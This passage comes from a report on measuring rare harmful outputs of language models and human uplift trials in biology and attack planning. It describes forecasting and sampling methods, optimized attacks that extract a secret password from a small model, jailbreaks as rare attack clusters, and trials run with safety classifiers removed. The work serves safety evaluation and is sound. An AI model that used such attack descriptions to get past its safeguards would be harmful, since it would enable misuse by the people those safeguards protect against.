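Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. To forecast it, an analyst finds the n at which Q(n) reaches that level. In the example, Q(n) reaches 1% at about 6.6 million queries, so roughly one query in 6.6 million would produce the behavior at least 1% of the time.

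Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer when each query gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues use simulation to estimate aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of many queries produces a harmful answer. They draw ordinary queries from the test results and extreme ones from the fitted line. Aggregate risk can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. For example, if each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

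### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose ten chemical and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each. The researchers split the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, so they could check each forecast against the actual worst query. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, which had not yet been trained to refuse.

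For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and calculates how high the maximum should be. The many ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for the extreme ones. The table shows each method's average error as a factor, so 10 means forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
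|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | about 50 | about 240 |
| Behavior frequency | about 6 | about 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | about 20 | about 330 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when it used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates matter more for safety than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

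The average error was a factor of 50 even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the misses were very large. Even if every forecast within a factor of ten had been off by exactly that factor, the rest would have to be off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that such errors made little practical difference, and the average gap between forecast and true probability was below 0.02. Larger evaluation sets reduced the average error, which for deployments of 10,000 queries fell from a factor of about 140 with 100 test queries to about 19 with 1,000.

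In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues wrote one set sentence about each substance and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence, or a keyword at the right place in it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a researcher can calculate even extremely small probabilities by multiplying those of the words in the sentence, without sampling any answers. But this calculation leaves out answers that give the same information in other words, so the probability of the set sentence can be far lower than the probability of a harmful answer.

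In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted every answer that contained the keyword. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When no test query had an elicitation probability above one half but some deployment query did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. This is encouraging because counting keywords in whole answers is closer to what a developer wants to know. However, the largest deployment had 10,000 queries, and the sampling could not distinguish an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 from zero.

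Unlike real attackers, the simulated attackers were all non-adaptive, meaning that they did not change their approach after a refusal. The evaluation and deployment queries also came from the same generator. Jones and colleagues therefore tested whether forecasts stay accurate when the number of similar queries grows, but not whether they stay accurate when the queries change. Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their evaluation sets. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would require an enormous number of queries.

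Some decisions need only a comparison between two forecasts. For example, a team searching for a model's weaknesses may have to choose between a cheap model that writes many attack queries and an expensive one that writes fewer but better ones. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to make this choice in 223 settings and were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options actually differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

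### Why the forecasts run high, and when they run low

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the method's errors come from. Measured as the forecast score minus the true score of the worst query,

forecast error = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term exists because the ten highest scores depend on luck. In a test of 1,000 queries, the method treats the highest score as the one-in-1,000 level, but the query behind it may be a one-in-300 or a one-in-5,000 case. This scatter tends to make the fitted line too flat. A flatter line reaches the one-in-100,000 level at a higher score, so the forecast is too high on average, even if the true tail is perfectly straight.

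Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the size of this bias and confirmed it with a million simulated trials at each of several deployment sizes. In the invented example above, suppose the worst of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴. An average forecast from 1,000 queries would be about 1.6 × 10⁻³, or four times too high. The bias grows as forecasts extrapolate further. Jones and colleagues had noticed the same pattern when comparing attack models.

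The curvature term appears when the true tail bends. The forecast is too high if high scores become rarer faster than the straight line implies, and too low if they become rarer more slowly. This term depends on the model and the queries, so developers cannot apply a standard correction for it.

The occupancy term covers rare clusters of bad queries that the test set misses. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works very well on the model. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will include about ten. If the test misses them, the forecaster fits the line only to ordinary queries, and the worst query in deployment can be far more dangerous than forecast.

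Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of research by Jones and colleagues, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. But many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and someone who measured only the water above it couldn't tell it was there.

Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated the problem with a small language model that was given a secret password in its instructions and told never to reveal it. Most of the test prompts were moderately skilled attempts to extract the password, and a few were attacks that a program had optimized against the model. In one illustration, the highest probability of a leak was about 93%, but the estimate from the fitted line was about 35%.

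For catastrophic misuse, this is probably the most worrying kind of error. A new jailbreak that only a few people know is the sort of rare cluster a test set would miss. The method usually overestimates, which gives a developer some margin, but a factor of four is little protection against a jailbreak that turns a one-in-a-million answer into a likely one.

The remainder includes any other effect, such as a ceiling on the scores that the test set is too small to reach. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such effects in a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, using measures such as the length and toxicity of the response. They extrapolated from 5,000 conversations to 50,000, and the size of the error differed so widely between measures that a correction that fixed the forecast for one would have made it worse for another.

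The researchers also tried training models to fail more predictably. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only about 1.4-fold in three runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, where the forecasts were already better. The simplest version of the training often made failures more predictable by making them more likely, so the researchers had to block changes that raised a query's risk. The training data also contained examples of the rare attacks, so a developer could not use the same method for a type of attack it had never seen.

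### Importance sampling

The Gumbel-tail method needs an elicitation probability for every test query. To measure the probability of any harmful answer, rather than one specific sentence, evaluators normally sample many answers and count the harmful ones. This takes too many samples when harmful answers are very rare.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler version of this problem for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. They asked how often a randomly generated prompt would make a particular token (a word or part of a word) the model's most likely next output. They compared several methods, including importance sampling, for estimating probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Later researchers extended this approach to complete answers.

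Importance sampling means drawing samples from a process in which the rare event is common, then giving each sample a weight that corrects for the change. Suppose a model answers a certain request harmfully once in 10,000 times, and an altered version of it does so half the time. A researcher samples from the altered model. If a particular harmful answer has a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the original model and 5 × 10⁻³ under the altered one, the researcher counts it as 10⁻⁶ ÷ (5 × 10⁻³), or 0.0002 of an answer. If half the samples are harmful and their average weight is 0.0002, the estimate comes to 0.0001, which is the correct rate. In general, for k samples,

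estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability of answer xᵢ under the original model, q(xᵢ) is its probability under the altered model, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But if the two models differ too much, a few samples with very large weights dominate the estimate, and it varies greatly from one run to the next.

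Angell and colleagues make the altered model by adjusting the original's internal activity so that it refuses less often. They then blend it with the original to keep the two from differing too much. An automatic search on a tenth of the queries finds the settings that should give the most stable estimates. With 1,000 samples per query from the altered model, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report matching ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

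Ordinary sampling is a weak check on probabilities this small. If the true rate is one in 10,000, 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average, and 37% of the time they contain none. Angell and colleagues excluded queries with no harmful answers from the comparison. They report some estimates far below this range, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to confirm by ordinary sampling.

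Because their estimates take less computation, they could also study how much the wording of a request matters. Grok-3, a model from xAI, wrote 25 rewordings of each request except four about biosecurity, which it declined to reword. The rewordings kept roughly the same meaning and were not meant to trick the model, but many changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability from 5 × 10⁻¹² to about one in 670. A developer who measured only the original wording would have concluded that this request posed almost no risk.

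Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and their predictions were close to the measured risk. This was an easier test than those of Jones and colleagues, because the predicted set was only 2.3 times as large as the set used to make the predictions and contained other wordings of the same requests.

Importance sampling also has a weakness similar to the occupancy problem. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the altered process must cover every kind of failure, and that building one usually requires the knowledge the researcher is trying to gain. If the altered model produces mostly obvious harmful answers, a few hundred samples may contain no subtler ones, and the estimate will usually be too low. The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, which outside researchers rarely have for leading commercial models.

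### Methods from physics

Physicists and chemists have long used special techniques to study events that almost never occur in an ordinary simulation. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, ICML 2026) adapts these techniques to a tiny model that writes children's stories.

Their algorithm starts with a complete story, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new story under a rule that favors the rare property being studied. Repeating this thousands of times pushes the stories toward extremes of that property. The researchers make the rule favor the property more strongly in ten stages, then combine the samples from all the stages and weight them to recover the probabilities under the original model.

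Dorman and colleagues applied this method to two measures, a story's reading difficulty and its probability under the model. With about the same amount of generated text, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. According to the conference's lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, it used 8 million generated texts to reach outputs that should occur only once in a hundred trillion.

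The researchers repeated the calculation on random selections of their simulation runs to obtain confidence intervals, and checked whether doubling the length of each run changed the estimates. Some of the most extreme estimates changed by nearly 100%, so the researchers trusted them only to give the right order of magnitude. Such estimates may still be useful in a risk calculation whose other inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

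Nobody has shown that this would work as well for dangerous answers. Reading difficulty rises gradually, so the algorithm can measure whether each change is an improvement. Harmfulness may stay at zero until a complete harmful answer appears, which would leave the algorithm with no signal to guide its search. Dorman and colleagues say that such cases need a substitute measure that rises smoothly and tracks the property of interest. A poor substitute could lead the search to outputs that score highly but lack that property. In their experiment, many of the stories with the highest reading difficulty scores were strings of repeated syllables that no one would write.

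*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) borrows another technique from physical simulation. The researchers generate many answers at once and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups. They copy answers in rare groups that seem likely to lead to harmful answers and discard some from common groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. At the end, they add up the weights of the harmful answers to get their estimate. All the text comes from the original model. The estimate is correct on average however they form the groups, but good grouping makes it more precise.

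They compared this with the method of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples and three categories of harmful request. They estimated the true rates by ordinary sampling at between 0.25% and 3.8%. The older method's average estimates were wrong by 31%, 44% and 129%, and the new one's by 14%, 16% and 26%. They were testing their own method and ran each method only five times, but the results suggest that the savings reported by Angell and colleagues do not hold for every set of requests.

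Both methods did less well in a test with a rarer event. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story model would give a toxic continuation of a certain opening, which happened about 1.2 times in 100,000. Their best version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision, but versions with poor grouping needed more than ordinary sampling. Even the best version's estimates typically varied between runs by more than the probability itself. The reference figure was also uncertain because it came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples.

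The weighted-ensemble method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. In another story test, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity and reused their existing samples. Angell and colleagues' method then gave an estimate that was 58% too low, because it had concentrated on the most toxic stories and missed most of the newly included ones. The best weighted-ensemble estimates were within about 2%. Developers revise their definitions of harmful content fairly often, so a method that can reuse old samples would save them work.

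### Whether a harmful answer would help anyone

A developer that knew the exact elicitation probability of every query would still need to know how much the answers raise anyone's chance of success, as with the invented Models A and B. A judge program or keyword search checks only what an answer looks like, and an answer can contain the right keyword but also a mistake that would ruin the attempt.

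Users may also be unable to pick out a rare correct answer. Suppose a model gives one correct answer in 10,000 attempts, along with 50 wrong answers that look just as convincing to a non-expert. A non-expert who picks one of these 51 answers at random has about a 2% chance of choosing the correct one. An expert might recognize it immediately, but would also be more likely to know the information already. The same elicitation probability can therefore lead to very different amounts of uplift, depending on who is asking and what they can do with the answer.

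## Laboratory trials of AI help for novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give an AI model to some people, withhold it from others and compare what they achieve. A randomized controlled trial assigns people to these two groups at random, so the groups should otherwise be similar. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless laboratory work that requires some of the same skills.

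In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, ran the largest such trial, with 153 beginners working in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

### How the Active Site trial worked

The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read online forums but not post in them. The 77 people in the AI group could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block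 dangerous requests or answers, so the trial measured uplift without this safeguard, not residual risk.

All participants received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to groups. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to work out which of the supplied materials to use, and could try each task as often as they liked.

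The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three were the core tasks, which together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. Participants did not carry the product of one task into the next. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

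Hong and colleagues publicly registered this outcome before the work began, which kept them from choosing a more favorable measure later. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which participants had used AI. After the laboratory work ended, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the amounts of material it had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. It made this change before anyone analyzing the results knew who was in which group.

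### Small differences in both directions

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
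|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

The clearest sign of help was in growing cells (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session or finished early, the success rates were 80% with AI and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). But excluding dropouts undoes some of the balance that random assignment creates, and testing several tasks separately gives a fair chance of finding one such result by luck. The AI group also finished growing its cells about six days sooner on average.

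Hong and colleagues split the later four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

Because so few people finished the core tasks, the team added an unplanned Bayesian analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. The team estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all was about 86%. For the core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, even though the AI group did slightly worse in the raw counts. This estimate is above 1 because the analysis assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the AI group's better results in growing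 cells raise it. That assumption seems reasonable, but the DNA results suggest that AI may help a lot with one task and not at all with another.

### What the null result excludes

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that AI makes no difference. The confidence interval shows which differences fit the data, and a reader can calculate a rough one from the raw counts. The standard error of the difference is

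√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points. The observed difference is −1.4 points, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −8.8 to 6.1. This formula is unreliable when successes are so few. Hong and colleagues used a better method, which starts from a separate interval for each group (2.0% to 12.6% with AI and 2.8% to 14.5% without) and gives the range in the table, −9.9 to 6.9.

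The result is therefore strong evidence against a large effect in these conditions. Forecasters surveyed beforehand had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed. That 15-point difference lies outside the interval, as does a 10-point rise like that of the hypothetical Model A. But the data are consistent with AI doubling the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, or cutting it by more than half.

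Hong and colleagues designed their trial expecting a much bigger effect and much easier tasks. Their pilot suggested that 58.5% of the internet group would assemble DNA and 42% would produce a virus, but only 18% and 12% did. At the success rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

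An invented calculation shows how much this uncertainty matters for a risk threshold. Suppose that one group makes a serious attempt every two years, that its chance of completing the laboratory work is 6.6%, and that it then has a 1% chance of completing everything else an attack requires. If AI multiplies the chance of laboratory success by 1.32 and changes nothing else, it adds

0.5 × (0.066 × 0.32) × 0.01 ≈ 0.000106

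or about one in 9,500, to the yearly probability of an attack. That is just over a limit of one in 10,000. At the top of the credible interval, the added risk is more than four times the limit, and at the bottom, AI reduces the risk. Someone who knew every other number exactly still could not tell from this trial whether the models should pass.

### How many participants a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

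n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 432 people per group, and a slightly more exact version gives 435. That is nearly six times the size of the Active Site trial. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, a trial would need about 23,500 people per group.

Both examples involve a doubling, but a doubling is much harder to detect when successes are rare, because the trial's ability to detect it depends roughly on how many successes it produces. To detect a doubling reliably, researchers need enough participants to expect 22 to 24 successes in the internet group. The internet group in the Active Site trial had five successes.

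A trial with about 100 people per group would probably detect Model A's rise from 2% to 12%. The limit of one in 10,000 in that example allowed a rise to at most 2.02%, and detecting a rise that small would take about 7.7 million people per group. Trials of a practical size can therefore show that a model is far over such a limit, but not that it is under it.

Researchers can use fewer participants by testing each stage of a task separately. Suppose a task has three stages, each with a 10% chance of success, so that 0.1% of people complete all three. If everyone attempts every stage from a prepared starting point, and researchers multiply the three success rates, roughly 800 people per group are enough to detect a doubling of the overall rate. But this assumes that people who succeed at one stage are no more likely than others to succeed at the next. In practice, a careful person is likely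 to do better at every stage, and early mistakes may cause problems in later stages.

### Why AI didn't help more

The participants sent the models an average of 23 messages a day. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out what went wrong in an experiment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

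One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organization SecureBio, object that this term covers very different skills. Pipetting and sterile work take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure can take years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher. But the low success rates in the other two core tasks show that eight weeks was not enough for most people to learn all three tasks.

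Wrong advice from the models also seems to have been a large part of the problem. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the DNA task for SecureBio and the research institute RAND. Participants in this task had to choose the right pieces and the right way to join them before starting any laboratory work.

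Of the 60 people who requested materials, 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. Poor technique had seemed to explain most of the failures because the original records showed that 56 people requested the correct materials, but many people had requested several options at once, with the correct pieces among them.

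If all 60 had received correct advice and 41% had succeeded, the AI group's success rate would have been about 32% instead of 16%, compared with 18% for the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. It would still have to show that better advice leads to more finished work.

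### The Los Alamos pilot and later evidence

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted the three-day task of making bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each person could try twice.

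On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without finished all three days. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had finished, and a laboratory test confirmed the protein for three with AI and two without. If AI made no difference, a final result at least this favorable to AI would occur half the time. Experts briefly helped people who got stuck, so the figures don't show what either group could have done without the experts.

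In early sessions, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. Observers saw that it often told people to press a red button on machines that had none. Participants found this version distracting and relied on its text. The o1 model seemed to solve the problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like theirs should describe how AI helps or misleads people rather than aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. They suggested running a few large studies to find the points where AI makes a difference, then turning those points into tests that developers can run on every new model. This would help developers decide where to put safeguards, but it would provide the uplift figure needed for a risk threshold only if someone also measured how well the tests predict success in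 the laboratory.

No trial of comparable size with experienced participants or 2026 models appears to have been published since. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relied on the Active Site trial for its figures on novices in the laboratory. MATS's *Active Site* page, which advertises research fellowships, lists expert uplift and AI-directed laboratory automation among the subjects Active Site is considering. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall described a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. That report did not assign people to work with or without AI, so it cannot be used to estimate uplift.

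### From volunteers to attackers

Several features of the Active Site trial could make its estimate of uplift too low for a real attacker. Participants could use the models only during their sessions and had eight weeks in total, while a determined person might spend years. Nobody built special software around the models or connected them to automated equipment. Volunteers paid by the hour, even with a bonus for staying to the end, may give up on a frustrating model sooner than someone committed to a cause. The models were also at least six months old when the results appeared in February 2026.

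Other features of the study could make the estimate too high. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which an attacker using a commercial service would have to get around. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks, especially DNA assembly. AI might be less useful when the work is more complicated and a person has to use the product of each step in the next.

Supplying the laboratory could have made the trial either understate or overstate the uplift from AI. An attacker would have to find equipment and materials without attracting attention, so both groups probably had a much better chance of success than they would have had on their own. The trial's success rates are therefore a poor estimate of an attacker's chances, but the difference between the groups is not necessarily exaggerated. The trial missed any help AI can give with finding suppliers or setting up a laboratory.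 But if AI is no use for those stages, most people it helped in the laboratory would still fail at another stage, and the absolute uplift over a whole attack would be much smaller than in the trial.

The restrictions on outside help have a similar effect. Participants couldn't email an expert or ask a question on a forum, although a real attacker could do both under a false pretext. A trial could let both groups use these sources and still measure AI's contribution, because AI access would still be the only planned difference between them. AI might then add less, because participants could get answers elsewhere.

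Critics of the trial also argue that novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with partial training can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so AI may help such a person overcome a specific obstacle long before it can guide a beginner through the whole process. If so, a company that waits for evidence that AI helps novices will act too late.

The reason to study novices is that they far outnumber trained people. If one person in a million wanted to carry out a mass killing, a population of 300 million would contain 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 people with biology doctorates would contain 0.2 on average. A trained attacker would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as an untrained one for the two groups to cause the same number of attacks. This is possible for complex weapons, since an untrained person's chance of success may be close to zero. The comparison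 holds only if trained people are no more likely than others to want to do harm.

The participants in the trial fell between these extremes. Nearly nine in ten were studying or had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and those who took a test of nonverbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population. They were similar to the people with "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The trial is therefore quite relevant to that threshold but much less relevant to the higher one, which concerns scarce expertise.

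Trials with experts would need a different design, because experts differ so much that random assignment could easily produce unequal groups. Researchers could have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and vary the order. Comparing each expert's two results would reduce the number of people needed. The tasks would have to be equally difficult, and what someone learned from AI in the first task could still help them in the second.

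### Cost, timing and repeat trials

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, described its lessons in a post for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 and $2.9 million for two leading sets of biology test questions. He thought staff were harder to find than money, since the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work.

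At the same price per person, a trial with 435 people per group would cost about $11 million, and one with 23,500 per group would cost nearly $600 million. The true figures would probably be lower because, as Righetti notes, most of the costs are fixed. Even so, only the smaller trial seems like one that AI companies or governments would pay for.

Timing is a more serious difficulty, because companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes separate trials about every six months, which would test several models together and check whether the quicker tests used for each release are still a good guide. If a trial found more uplift than expected, companies could tighten the safeguards on models already in use. He points out that this works only if the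 release can be reversed and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It would not work for a model whose weights have been published, because the company cannot take them back.

He also wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because the programs that block dangerous requests took months to develop. Companies could decide in advance which results would make them turn the safeguards on.

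Repeat trials would be useful even at the present size. If the internet group's success rate stayed near 6.6%, about 80 people per group would be enough to detect a rise of 15 percentage points with 80% power. Six trials in three years would recruit about 900 people, enough to detect an average rise from 5% to 10%. However, the pooled result would be an average across models that companies had mostly replaced by then.

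## Trials on written tasks and attack plans

In written trials, participants answer questions or write plans, which experts then grade. These trials are quicker and cheaper than laboratory trials, and they can cover stages of an attack that nobody could safely act out. Some have found that AI helps novices a great deal, whereas the Active Site trial found no clear difference. But nobody carries out the plans, so researchers have to judge how much a better answer would raise the chance of a successful attack.

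### The first trials of attack plans

In 2024, RAND published a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in which 15 small teams planned biological attacks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. The study found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (P = 0.64), according to a summary in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI ran a larger study the same year, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons it made.

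RAND's teams used ordinary versions of the models, which refused some of their requests, while OpenAI provided a research version of GPT-4 with weaker guardrails. RAND's result therefore partly reflects how well the safeguards of 2023 worked against people with little practice at getting around them. OpenAI's result comes closer to measuring what the model could contribute without safeguards. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested were far weaker than today's.

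### Novices with and without AI on biology questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants worked on eight sets of difficult tasks that could be done at a computer. Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds did the tasks that required programming, usually one each. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the remaining questions over two months, alternating between using only the internet and using the internet together with leading models from 2025.

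The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but an odds ratio is somewhat larger than the ratio of the accuracies. They estimate that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high.

One of the eight sets came from the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person gets credit only for picking exactly the true ones. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI. Guessing could explain much of the 5.1%, since a random choice is right one time in 16 when there are four statements. Virologists without AI scored 22.2%.

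Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on sets such as the VCT. The comparison shows that a novice with AI can match an expert who has less time and no AI, but not that AI turns novices into experts.

AI made no clear difference on the longest task, which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Both groups were given the published paper behind the task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that not having to find it removed much of AI's advantage. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is weak evidence either way.

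### When the AI does better without its user

On most of the sets, the best AI model working alone scored higher than novices using AI. In a test of molecular biology techniques, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. The novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying that model's answers. Participants did better than the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, but a few had found some of the questions posted in full online.

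The novices had trouble judging which answers to trust. More than 80% of those with AI tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. In these tests, people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

A trial with human users measures how well a particular group of people uses a model, so a poor result does not show that the model cannot help. Users may later learn to ask better questions, or someone may write software that lets the model do more of the task itself. The uplift from a model can therefore grow after its release, without any change to the model that would prompt the developer to test it again.

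Testing the model alone has the opposite weakness. A high score shows that the model can supply the knowledge, but not that a novice would ask for it, recognize it or be able to act on it. Zhang and colleagues' results show that the gap between the model alone and novices using it can be about a factor of two on written questions, where copying an answer takes no skill. The gap could be much larger for work that people must do by hand.

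### A larger trial of attack plans

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a trial in which 527 participants planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants had completed at least one relevant college course but not a relevant degree, except those planning nuclear attacks, who needed no background. For each type of weapon, one group planned for a day with only the internet, and another planned for a day with an unreleased AI model. A third group wrote plans without AI on the first day and revised them with AI on the second. The trial could measure separately whether AI helps people write a plan from scratch and whether it helps them improve an existing one.

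At least two scientific experts and two experts on terrorism or crime rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI. They judged each stage assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, then estimated the probability that the whole plan would work. Gupta and colleagues called an improvement "material" if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

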